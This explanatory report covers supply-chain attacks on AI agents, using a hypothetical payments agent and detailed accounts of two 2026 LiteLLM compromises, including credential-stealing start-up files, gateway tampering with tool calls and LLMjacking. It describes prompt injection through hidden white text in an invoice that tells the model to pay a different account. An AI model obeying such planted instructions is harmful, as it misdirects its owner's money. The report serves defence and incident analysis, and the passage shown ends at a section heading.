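# Supply-chain attacks on AI agents through their libraries, model providers and cloud platforms

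## What an agent depends on and how a compromise reaches it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as database queries or payments, that software then carries out. Very little of what an agent runs on belongs to its owner, who downloads software libraries from a public repository, pays one company for access to the model and rents the computer from another. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim by compromising something the victim already trusts and uses.

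Supply-chain attacks predate AI agents. In 2020 intruders at the American company SolarWinds hid malicious code in updates to Orion, its network-monitoring product, and the company shipped those updates to its customers, including government agencies. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library included in most Linux systems.

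CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a supply-chain attack as one in which an intruder enters a software vendor's network and tampers with the product before the vendor ships it. This description fits SolarWinds but fits a hosted language model poorly, because the model's customers receive answers, not software. ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines a supply-chain attack more broadly as a combination of at least two attacks, one on a supplier and one that uses the supplier to reach a customer's assets. The customer may also be a supplier to others.

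### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, a developer sends it the task together with a list of tools, which are operations such as "look up an account", each with a name and the parameters it needs. The model's answer can then contain a tool call, a structured passage that names one of the tools and fills in its parameters. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives access to account details and refunds for lost orders as examples. The developer's own program picks the tool call out of the answer, runs the matching code and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of labour flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." (For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, so the provider does part of the executing as well.)

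The program works in a loop. It sends a request to the model, and if the answer contains a tool call, it executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool call. A bank statement that the agent fetched in its second step is therefore normally sent to the model in every later step. The program executes a tool call if the name matches a tool and the parameters are valid, although nothing in the text proves that the model wrote it.

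In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) stresses that each use of a tool has a real-world effect that may be irreversible. A bank transfer is one example.

### The layers underneath

A dependency is any outside component or service that an agent needs to run. The closest ones are libraries, packages of ready-made code that run inside the agent's process with all its permissions. Developers download them from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Most libraries need other libraries, which the installer downloads automatically. These additional libraries, which the agent's owner never chose, are transitive dependencies. Each library also depends on its maintainers, their registry accounts and the release pipeline, which is the automated system that builds, signs and publishes new versions.

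Many companies put a gateway, also called a router, relay or proxy, between the agent and the model. This is software or a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers and often holds the keys to them. It lets a company switch models without rewriting its programs. The encrypted connection from the agent ends at the gateway, and a new one begins there. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gateway therefore handles every message in plain text, and that no provider offers a cryptographic check that an answer reached the customer as the model produced it. A gateway also depends on the libraries in its code, the cloud that hosts it and sometimes a further gateway upstream. LiteLLM is both a gateway and a Python library that developers can install. Attackers compromised it in March 2026, and in October a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody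 had revoked let attackers steal access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub and put a malicious release on PyPI, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack* (2026).

The model provider is the company that runs the language model and answers requests over the internet. It in turn depends on software libraries, data centres that may belong to others, contractors who handle its customers' data, and training data from many sources. The cloud platform underlies everything else. It supplies the agent's computer and network, the identity system that determines which programs can open what, and usually a store for the agent's secrets.

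One company can supply several of these layers. Microsoft publishes a popular library for building agents, runs the Azure cloud and owns GitHub, where many other suppliers keep their code and release pipelines. Some agents also connect to new tools and services while they run, so the list of what they depend on can grow after they start.

### The payments agent

An invented example shows the damage a compromise in each layer can do. A company uses an agent to read invoices and bank statements and to pay its suppliers. The agent is a Python program that runs on a cloud platform in a container, a sealed bundle of a program and its libraries. It calls a hosted model through a gateway. For each invoice, the model may issue tool calls to query the supplier database. Its final tool call gives the payee's account number, the amount and the invoice number, and the program turns this into an order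 to the bank.

To do its work the agent holds four credentials, that is, secrets that grant access to a system.

| Credential | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Model provider key | Send requests to the model at the company's expense |
| Cloud role | Act as the agent on the cloud platform, for instance to open stored files |
| Database password | Query supplier records, including bank details |
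| Bank payment credential | Order payments from the company's account |

The agent releases payments of up to €10,000 on its own, and a person approves larger ones. A few lines in the agent's own code check the amount in the tool call against this limit before the order goes out. The bank does not enforce this limit.

### Five routes to the agent

A compromised library brings hostile code into the agent's process. On 17 November 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building agents, to PyPI, where it gets about 41,000 downloads a week. Benjamin Read (2026) reports in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the cloud-security company Wiz, that installing either version left behind a small file of a type that Python processes each time it starts. The hostile code then ran with every Python program in that environment, including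 programs that never used the library. Nobody had confirmed how the attacker got in. The main branch of the project's public source code was clean, which suggests that the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly. Both versions were gone from PyPI about 55 minutes after the first one appeared.

The code in agent-framework only stole secrets, but code in that position can do whatever the agent can. In the payments agent, it could replace the few lines that compare an amount with €10,000, so that a transfer of €400,000 would go to the bank without anyone's approval.

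Stolen credentials remain dangerous after the hostile code has gone. The agent-framework stealer copied environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts, if their names contained strings such as TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD or KEY. It also searched the environments of up to 300 other processes, read credential files, and requested identity tokens for twelve Azure resources from the cloud platform. It sent everything in a single message. Luckily for any other victims, the attackers collected these messages through a free account at a public web service, and Read found that the account captured 50 at most.

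Developers often keep passwords and keys in environment variables. If the payments agent had stored its bank payment credential this way and installed either version, that message could have included the credential. The thief could then order payments from any computer from which the bank accepts the credential. The €10,000 check would not stop these payments because it is in code that the thief does not run. Even if the company deleted the library, the thief could keep ordering payments until the company had the credential revoked. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) lists tokens for Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions among the targets. Both services run release pipelines, so a thief can use stolen tokens to prepare an attack on another supplier's customers.

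An attacker who controls the gateway can change a tool call after the model produces it and before the agent receives it, without needing code in the agent or the bank credential. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the format stays valid, so the agent's software accepts the altered command and runs it. Suppose the payments agent is handling a genuine invoice for €9,400. The gateway replaces the payee's account number with the attacker's, the amount passes the check, and the money goes to the attacker. Because the limit applies only to each single payment, twenty such invoices could send the attacker €188,000.

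A tampered or substituted model can produce the same false tool call without any interference in transit. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes supply-chain attacks on language-model systems, which modify the model's behaviour, from those on ordinary web software, which inject malware. This distinction is too neat for agents, since agent-framework carried conventional malware. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in a value that their code already has. The advice is meant to lighten the model's work, but it also helps against altered answers. If the payments agent took account numbers from its own supplier records and ignored any in the tool call, swapping the number would have no effect.

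Attackers can also simply read what the agent sends. The agent resends the conversation with each request, so the gateway and the model provider receive every invoice, account number and balance that the model works on, and an intruder at either company may find them in its logs. Anthropic notes that the code behind the tools stays with the customer, so the bank credential need not be exposed, but the other data can still be used for fraud. Someone who has read that a supplier's invoice for €60,000 falls due on the 14th can write to the company on the 10th, in that supplier's name and with the right invoice number, to announce new bank details. Requiring a person to approve the payment will not help if the letter convinces them. ENISA studied 24 supply-chain attacks from January 2020 to early July 2021 and found that 58% aimed at data and only 8% at financial resources. The sample is small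 and predates agents, but it gives little reason to treat data theft as the lesser threat.

Finally, a service the agent needs may stop working. Chu counts disruption among attackers' goals but considers it rare, because they seldom choose agents as their main target for it. But the payments agent can stop working even when it isn't the target. If an attack takes down the gateway, or the provider shuts off access while it investigates a breach, the agent gets no response to its requests and cannot pay invoices. A supplier whose payment was due that day may charge interest or hold back the next delivery.

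### Prompt injection, old flaws and accidents

Someone who wants to misdirect a payment can also send the company a PDF invoice with a line in white type that tells the model to pay a different account. This is prompt injection, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The attacker has compromised no supplier, and the library, gateway and provider all work as they should. The survey therefore lists an adversary who controls outside content, such as web pages, PDFs and emails, separately from one who tampers with packages, model files or plug-ins. The two require separate defences, because neither signing packages nor filtering invoices protects against both.

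The tool call may look the same in the agent's log whatever the cause, with a wrong account number in a valid format. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare what the agent received with the provider's record of the model's output. A mismatch suggests that something between the provider and the agent, such as the gateway, changed the output. If the two match, the model produced the wrong number, and the investigator would check the invoice first.

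An unpatched flaw is a more ordinary problem. ENISA gives the example of Centreon, a company that makes monitoring software. For three years, attackers broke into organisations that ran outdated copies of its product on the open internet. The flaws were unintentional and nobody had compromised Centreon, so ENISA does not count the case as a supply-chain attack. The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. A company that installs every update immediately closes old flaws quickly, but is also the most likely to have installed agent-framework 1.26.1 during its 55 minutes on PyPI.

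ENISA also excludes look-alike packages, which are malicious uploads with names resembling a well-known package, because the attackers did not tamper with an existing package. Applied strictly, the same reasoning would exclude a gateway whose operator was dishonest from the start, since nobody attacked the supplier. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat malicious gateways as part of the supply chain. Their reading is more useful to a customer who already sends everything through a gateway, because an altered payment does the same harm whether the operator is dishonest or has been attacked.

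Some supply-chain failures are accidents. A fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, divides supply-chain threats into adversarial ones, such as tampering and counterfeits, and non-adversarial ones, such as poor quality and natural disasters. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which a problem in an open-source dependency of ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. In the first hours of a data leak or outage, a customer often cannot tell whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The supplier may not be able to say either. In 66% of the attacks that ENISA studied, suppliers did not know, or did not disclose, how the intruders had got in.

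## The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM, made by the start-up BerriAI, translates requests for more than 100 language models into one format. In the spring of 2026, users installed it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). By December, pepy.tech's *litellm* statistics page showed 114 million downloads in thirty days.

Only a small share of these downloads can come from people who chose LiteLLM. Automated build systems download the library repeatedly, and many agent frameworks install it as a transitive dependency because it saves their developers from writing separate code for every model provider. Integrity360, a security company, names CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among these frameworks. FutureSearch (2026), the company whose staff were the first to report the malicious release to PyPI, counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM.

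### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers started with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Thousands of projects run it automatically in their release pipelines. Trend Micro explains that scanners are attractive targets because they need broad access to whatever they scan, including environment variables, configuration files and the build machine's memory.

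The group behind the attack calls itself TeamPCP. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes it as a data-extortion group that became known in late 2025. According to Akamai, it had stolen an access token from Trivy about three weeks earlier by exploiting a badly configured workflow on GitHub. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March 2026 the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. The add-on had 77 version tags, which are labels that each point to one state of the code. The attackers moved 76 of them to malicious code, so projects that had long used one of those tags now received the malicious code instead.

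Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the altered add-on copied secrets from build machines, and that the attackers then used stolen credentials to break into more projects. By 23 March they had planted malicious code in more than 40 npm packages and in tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

LiteLLM was compromised the next day. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the steps of their pipeline shared one environment, the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI were stored there permanently as environment variables, and the pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. A malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the credentials.

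The evidence for how Trivy exposed LiteLLM's token is weaker than the founders' account suggests. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, an analysis for Boost Security, Proulx (2026) checked logs of the scanning job from 19 to 24 March and found that every run he sampled had installed a clean Trivy. LiteLLM did not use the GitHub add-on either. If Trivy was the route, he thinks a developer or another job most likely fetched the malicious program directly from GitHub or as a container image. PyPI also blames a token exposed through Trivy, so the general explanation is probably right, but Proulx could not establish which machine the token was stolen from. The scanning job alone could access more than 230 secrets.

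The attackers used the stolen credential to bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They uploaded version 1.82.8 about 15 minutes later. The malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code, and GitHub had no matching release. Users can detect this kind of mismatch by checking provenance records.

### Why the malware ran in programs that never used LiteLLM

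In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the module that runs LiteLLM as a gateway, and it ran only when a program loaded that module. The attackers removed this limit in 1.82.8 by adding a .pth start-up file like the one in the agent-framework releases. Python uses these files mainly to locate additional libraries, but it also executes certain lines in them as code, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM.

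The malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, command history and the SSH keys used to log in to other computers. It encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that BerriAI did not own but that would look legitimate in the network logs of a company using LiteLLM. It then installed itself as a background service called sysmon and kept checking another server for more programs to run.

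The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. A program in the cluster may hold a token that lets it give Kubernetes commands. If the malware found a usable token, it could create new containers with extensive rights over the machines they ran on. Datadog calls this the step that turns a compromised package into a compromised cluster, because the attackers could then reach the secrets of programs that had never installed LiteLLM.

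A programming mistake made the malware keep starting new processes until the machine it was running on crashed, and the crash led FutureSearch to the cause. Trend Micro thinks the thieves would have gone unnoticed if their code had been better. That may be too pessimistic, because researchers routinely scan new uploads to PyPI, although they had not reported this one before users did.

The attackers also tried to suppress the news. A researcher posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. An hour later the attackers, who by then controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, marked the warning as closed. Proulx counted 334 comments on it, 293 of them filler such as "Thanks, that helped!" Most of the filler came from accounts that real developers had held for years, which suggests the attackers had stolen those accounts too.

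### How long the two versions were available

Published estimates of how long the exposure lasted range from 40 minutes to more than six hours. The shortest comes from LiteLLM's own *Security Update* (2026), which gives a start of 10:39 UTC and a duration of about 40 minutes. PyPI counts 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI is in a better position to know because it carried out the quarantine. The 40-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with the order of events, since it would mean the exposure ended at about 11:19, before the public warning and before anyone had reported the malware to PyPI.

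PyPI gives durations without clock times and does not say which upload it counts from. The window closed at 13:11 UTC if it counts from the first, or at about 13:24 if it counts from the second, at about 10:52. The later time closely matches *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Explained*, a post on a developer site, which tells anyone who installed LiteLLM before 13:25 to assume they were compromised. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine at roughly 13:38. The best single estimate of how long the two versions were available, taken together, is therefore 2 hours 46 minutes, give or take perhaps 15 minutes.

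The longest windows are useful for finding installations that may be affected. LiteLLM treats every installation up to 16:00 UTC as suspect, and eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) mentions a window of more than six hours in an investigation by Google's team for its agent development kit. A company searching its own logs should use a generous window, because a false alarm does little harm.

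Download counts also depend on the period measured. FutureSearch found about 47,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes, and PyPI found more than 119,000 over the full period. Neither figure is the number of victims, because one build system can download a package dozens of times in a morning.

### The stolen data

For months, outsiders knew the malware's capabilities but could only guess what it had stolen. In August, two security companies published analyses of the stolen data. Hudson Rock had obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of the captures taken from build machines to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK (2026) reported more than 2,500 "potentially" affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

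CloudSEK's second number, which several news sites repeated, is misleading. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that it had counted captured files and transmissions, not distinct pipelines, so a pipeline that ran twenty times during the attack could appear twenty times in the count.

The number of organisations is uncertain too, because the analysts had to infer each file's owner from traces such as an email address or a server name, which can point to the wrong company. GitGuardian (2026) relays a case in which the email address belonged to SiriusXM, the radio company, but the server names showed that the breach was at its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owners, so those owners cannot be warned or included in any total.

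iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports Australian police estimates of more than 1,000 organisations, 500,000 stolen credentials and at least 300 GB of data. These estimates cover TeamPCP's whole campaign, so one would expect them to be higher than the figures for LiteLLM, but the police may have counted only what they could support with evidence.

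Far fewer victims have been confirmed. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. Two other confirmed cases began with Trivy and are not evidence of harm through LiteLLM. Checkmarx lost control of code repositories, and CERT-EU, the security team of the EU's institutions, assessed that thieves took about 91.7 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* (2026) names the London Stock Exchange Group and the reinsurer Munich Re among the organisations whose credentials the malware captured, but the capture does not show that anyone used them.

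On 2 July the FBI warned that people connected with TeamPCP would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original thefts. In August the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

On 27 August the Australian Federal Police announced the arrest of two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, who they allege are principal participants in TeamPCP. Krebs had learned the younger man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since. A conviction would not make the keys safe again, because several parties had copies of the stolen files before the arrests. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how yet another security company obtained them on 12 August.

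### Pinning

Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container for the gateway, were not affected. LiteLLM had pinned the image's dependencies to exact versions, and the image did not use the malicious packages. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner in its own pipeline.

If a company pins the version of its agent framework but the framework allows any recent version of LiteLLM, the installer will still fetch the newest one. Of the 2,337 dependent packages that FutureSearch examined, 88% had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A lock file closes this gap by listing every package the program needs, including transitive dependencies, each with its exact version and a cryptographic hash, which acts as a fingerprint of its contents. PyPI warns that the popular command pip freeze does not produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without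 hashes. Hashes matter because the code behind a label can change, as it did with the Trivy tags. Only a reference to the code's hash would have kept that change out.

PyPI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many installations were unpinned. At the normal rate of about 1,700 a minute, LiteLLM would have had some 258,000 installations in 152 minutes. The malicious versions had 119,000, or 46%. (This assumes that a Tuesday around midday is an average time, which it may not be.)

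For a company that always takes the newest version, the risk depends on when and how often it builds its software. One automatic build a day at a random hour has a 166/1,440, or about 11.5%, chance of falling into a window of 2 hours 46 minutes. If the window had lasted only 40 minutes, the chance would be 2.8%. But builds tend to happen during working hours, and in central Europe the window ran from 11:39 to 14:25 local time. A company there that builds once at a random time between 8:00 and 18:00 has a 28% chance of being hit. With ten builds a day, even at random hours of the day and night, the chance of at least one infected build rises to about 71%.

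A project that pins its dependencies is still exposed when it updates them. A developer who updated a lock file at noon UTC on 24 March would have recorded the malicious version and its correct hash, and every later build from that file would have installed that version for as long as a copy was available.

### Waiting, and when it does harm

The usual precaution is a waiting period, also called a cooldown. The developer sets the installer to ignore any version younger than a certain age, such as three days. A one-day wait would have been enough in March, because PyPI quarantined both LiteLLM versions within about three hours. It would also have blocked two malicious releases of Telnyx, a telephony library, which TeamPCP published on 27 March and which stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes.

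Waiting works because somebody else installs or inspects the new version first. A one-day wait would not stop malware that did nothing for its first week. The LiteLLM malware might have lasted longer if it had not crashed a computer.

Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes. Later in the spring, LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how its gateway checks callers' keys. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker sends text that the database runs as part of a command. The gateway can store its keys to model providers in that database, which makes it a valuable target. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, the version LiteLLM had told users to return to in March. Attackers began exploiting it about 36 hours after the public advisory was indexed.

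The following comparison shows that the two cases support opposite conclusions. It assumes that the repaired version came out with the advisory, but LiteLLM released the repair first, so the real delays would have been somewhat shorter.

| Waiting period | Malicious versions of 24 March | Repair of CVE-2026-42208 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% risk for one daily build | Available at once |
| One day | Avoided | Available 12 hours before the first attacks |
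| Three days | Avoided | 36 hours open to attack |
| Seven days | Avoided | 132 hours open to attack |

Based on these two cases alone, one day looks ideal, but the margin is thin and may shrink. LiteLLM now argues that AI agents can let attackers work out a flaw as soon as its patch is public.

Pinning a version and never revisiting it is worse than delaying updates for any limited period, because the user never gets later fixes. Version 1.83.10, which LiteLLM recommended after this flaw, was still the second most downloaded version in the autumn, with 8.9 million downloads in three months according to pepy.tech. By then, version 1.84.0 had fixed another flaw that let outsiders reach the gateway's management functions under certain conditions.

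An exception for security fixes removes most of the conflict. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose updates, compare the versions a project uses with published advisories. If an advisory covers an installed version and lists a fixed one, they skip the waiting period for that update by default. All other updates must wait. The malicious LiteLLM versions would not have qualified for the exception, because no advisory listed them as a fix.

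The exception cannot help until an advisory exists, and attackers who read the changed source code may find the flaw before then. In response, LiteLLM distributes repairs for the worst flaws through a private registry before making them public, but this helps only the companies with access to it. Attackers who control a maintainer's account could also try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent repair, with a matching advisory. In March, the attackers had enough control of Dholakia's account to close a security warning and make 70 private repositories public. A genuine repair may also require a brand-new version of another library, in which case the company must either let that library skip the wait too or do without the repair.

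### What the payments agent would have lost

Suppose the payments company has never heard of LiteLLM, but its agent framework requires the library. The company has no lock file, and its daily build starts at noon UTC on 24 March. The build machine installs version 1.82.8. The next Python program to run on that machine starts the malware, which steals the build's own secrets, such as the credential for uploading finished containers.

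When the new container starts, Python processes the .pth file before it runs any of the agent's code, so the theft begins before the agent opens an invoice. If the company keeps its secrets in environment variables, the malware copies the model provider key, the database password and the bank payment credential. It can also request credentials for the agent's cloud role, as the agent does. The language model is not involved, and the record of its answers and tool calls looks normal.

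The thief can use the database password only if the database accepts connections from outside. The bank payment credential is the worst loss, because the thief can use it without going through the agent or its €10,000 check. Keeping that credential separate from the agent, or restricting where the agent can send data, would have changed the outcome. If the container runs in a Kubernetes cluster and holds a token with enough permissions, the thief may also reach the company's accounting system.

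To recover, the company would have to revoke every credential the malware could have read on the build machine or in the agent, and rebuild both from clean copies. Datadog advises starting with credentials that can publish code, control build systems, read shared secrets or create infrastructure. If the agent can pay strangers, the company should call its bank before revoking any credentials.

A lock file from the week before would have prevented the loss, since the build would have installed an older LiteLLM. The same file would have mattered little for CVE-2026-42208 if the agent used LiteLLM only as a library, because the flaw is in the gateway's check of callers' keys, which such an agent does not perform. If the company also ran LiteLLM as its gateway, it could reasonably wait until new library releases were three days old before installing them for the agent, and install security fixes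 for the gateway the day they appeared.

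## The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM was compromised for the second time on 21 October 2026, seven months after the first, when the company's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version. In March the attackers had uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, so users could have noticed that the pipeline never produced them, but that check would not have exposed the October version.

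### A leaked key that still worked

LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), begins on 27 May, when somebody at the company added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write and propose code changes to GitHub repositories. The company soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

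Overwriting a file on GitHub does not make its contents secret again, because GitHub usually keeps the old version available to anyone who knows its hash. Wang's analysis links to the old version of this file, and other people may have copied it before it was overwritten. A leaked key remains usable until the system it opens stops accepting it, which the owner can confirm by trying to log in with it. The security company SOCRadar notes that the March attack also began with a credential that had not been fully revoked.

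LiteLLM's master key had been public for 136 days when an attacker used it on 10 October. The Agent Platform only needed a GitHub token that could propose changes in a few repositories, but its token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, so the attacker could change any of the company's repositories. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it does not require this of someone using a token from its command-line program, because the owner passed the two-factor check when creating the token.

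Early reports give a different explanation of how the attackers got in. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a digest for Korean developers, reports that LiteLLM believed at the time that the token came from the logs of an internal server. The company has since replaced that explanation with Wang's.

### How the attacker made an official release

The attacker used the owner's token to add automated workflows to LiteLLM's repositories that copied the secrets available to the company's builds. These secrets included GitHub tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights and tokens for other internal systems, which the attacker searched mainly for keys to model providers. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026), an analysis for the security company Socket, independently dates the workflows to 10 October.

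LiteLLM publishes from a separate repository called project-releaser. Its workflow fetches the source code, builds the packages and sends them to the public registries. The attacker tried to make the workflow fetch code from a hostile repository, but very few people could approve changes to project-releaser and the attacker could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change.

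A release normally also needed two people. An authorised engineer started it, and a second person approved it using an account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

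Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device rule too, so relaxing the rule probably did not decide the outcome. But removing it would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit log. Wang thinks the attacker used separate identities to avoid such entries.

### Exposure on 21 October

Park gives exact times for each place where the malicious version was available. Rounded to the minute, in UTC, they are:

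| Registry | From | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:40 | 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:47 | 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | 11:47 | 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 14:20 for both container registries, so a company searching its logs should use the later time. The release came out at 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC, and the Docker images stayed up longest because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

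The malicious image was available on Docker Hub under the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable. The last three are reassigned to a new image when LiteLLM publishes one. The official image had been clean in March, so a company that switched to it for safety could have been worse off in October.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. As in March, this is not a count of victims. At December's rate of 114 million downloads in thirty days, LiteLLM would have had about 272,000 in those 103 minutes. The malicious version's share was therefore 18%, compared with 46% in March, perhaps because more users had started pinning versions. The comparison is rough because the March and October counts come from different sources and the normal rate in October may have been lower than in December.

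*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports two malicious programs in the package. Both ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, through the same kind of start-up mechanism as in March. The first stole credentials, including the model provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database, and sent them to litellm.dev, a look-alike address registered on 13 October. The second was a backdoor that ran the stealer again every hour and downloaded more code from the attacker.

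Using the installer pip to replace LiteLLM would start the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. Park therefore advises users to delete the malicious files first, then install version 1.106.2 and replace every secret that the machine could access.

### LLMjacking

Wiz saw stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in use within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Counting from 11:40 puts the first tests at about 16:10 at the latest, less than two hours after LiteLLM removed the last image.

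This is a typical first step in LLMjacking, in which criminals use somebody else's account to run AI models at the owner's expense. Thieves can easily use or resell access to a model, and they don't have to move money out of a bank. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release, but a victim might not know about one until an invoice arrives.

LLMjackers often do not need malware. In *Off Guard*, another analysis for Wiz, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet and found that 9.6%, or nearly 300, accepted a default master key or required no login.

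Suppose the payments company runs LiteLLM as its gateway from the main-stable image, and the gateway restarts with the newest image at 12:30 UTC on 21 October. The malware copies the model provider keys from the gateway's database, but not the bank payment credential, which is in the agent's own container. The attacker can then run up the company's model bill. If that exhausts the account's quota, or the provider suspends the account for abuse, the agent stops paying invoices. The backdoor also gives the attacker control of a machine that handles every tool call in plain text.

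### What the signatures proved

After March, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, which replaces permanent upload credentials like those the attackers had stolen. A project's maintainers tell PyPI which workflow in which GitHub repository may publish its package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI compares this statement with the registered details and, if they match, grants a short-lived upload token. About 45,000 projects had adopted the method by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*.

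Trusted publishing proves that an upload came from the registered workflow, but not that the person who started the workflow was authorized to do so or that the workflow fetched the right code.

LiteLLM also signed its container images with Cosign, a signing tool. A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. In October the pipeline had access to the key, so it signed the malicious image as it would any other.

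A provenance attestation is a signed record that links a package's hash to the service that built it, the workflow and usually the source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades how far users can trust such records. Its first build level requires that a record exist, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to isolate builds well enough that a malicious one cannot forge its own record. A release like 1.107.0 could satisfy all three levels because the official workflow really had built the package, so the attacker did not need to forge anything.

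Such evidence is still worth checking, because it would have exposed the March uploads and would expose an image that someone altered after signing. But it can only show where a package came from, so it would not have exposed the malicious package of 21 October, which came from the correct source.

### The npm flaw

A flaw in npm's version of trusted publishing could have produced misleading evidence without any stolen credentials. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by Bloom Security, which named the flaw SlugFest. npm recognised a trusted repository by its GitHub name rather than by the permanent ID that GitHub also gives each repository.

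If a developer renames or deletes a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and create a repository with the same address. A system that compares only names would then accept the stranger's workflow as the trusted one. The resulting provenance record would contain the correct repository name, but a different person would control the repository. In LiteLLM's case, the attacker had taken over the genuine repository, so comparing IDs instead of names would not have helped.

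Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. LiteLLM alone gets about eleven times as many in a month, so most of these packages were probably obscure. Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them, but that package had not necessarily been hijacked. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

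Few people would have caught a bad package by checking its provenance manually. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. At that volume, software has to do the checking, so an error in what it compares affects every installation.

### Checks that could have stopped the release

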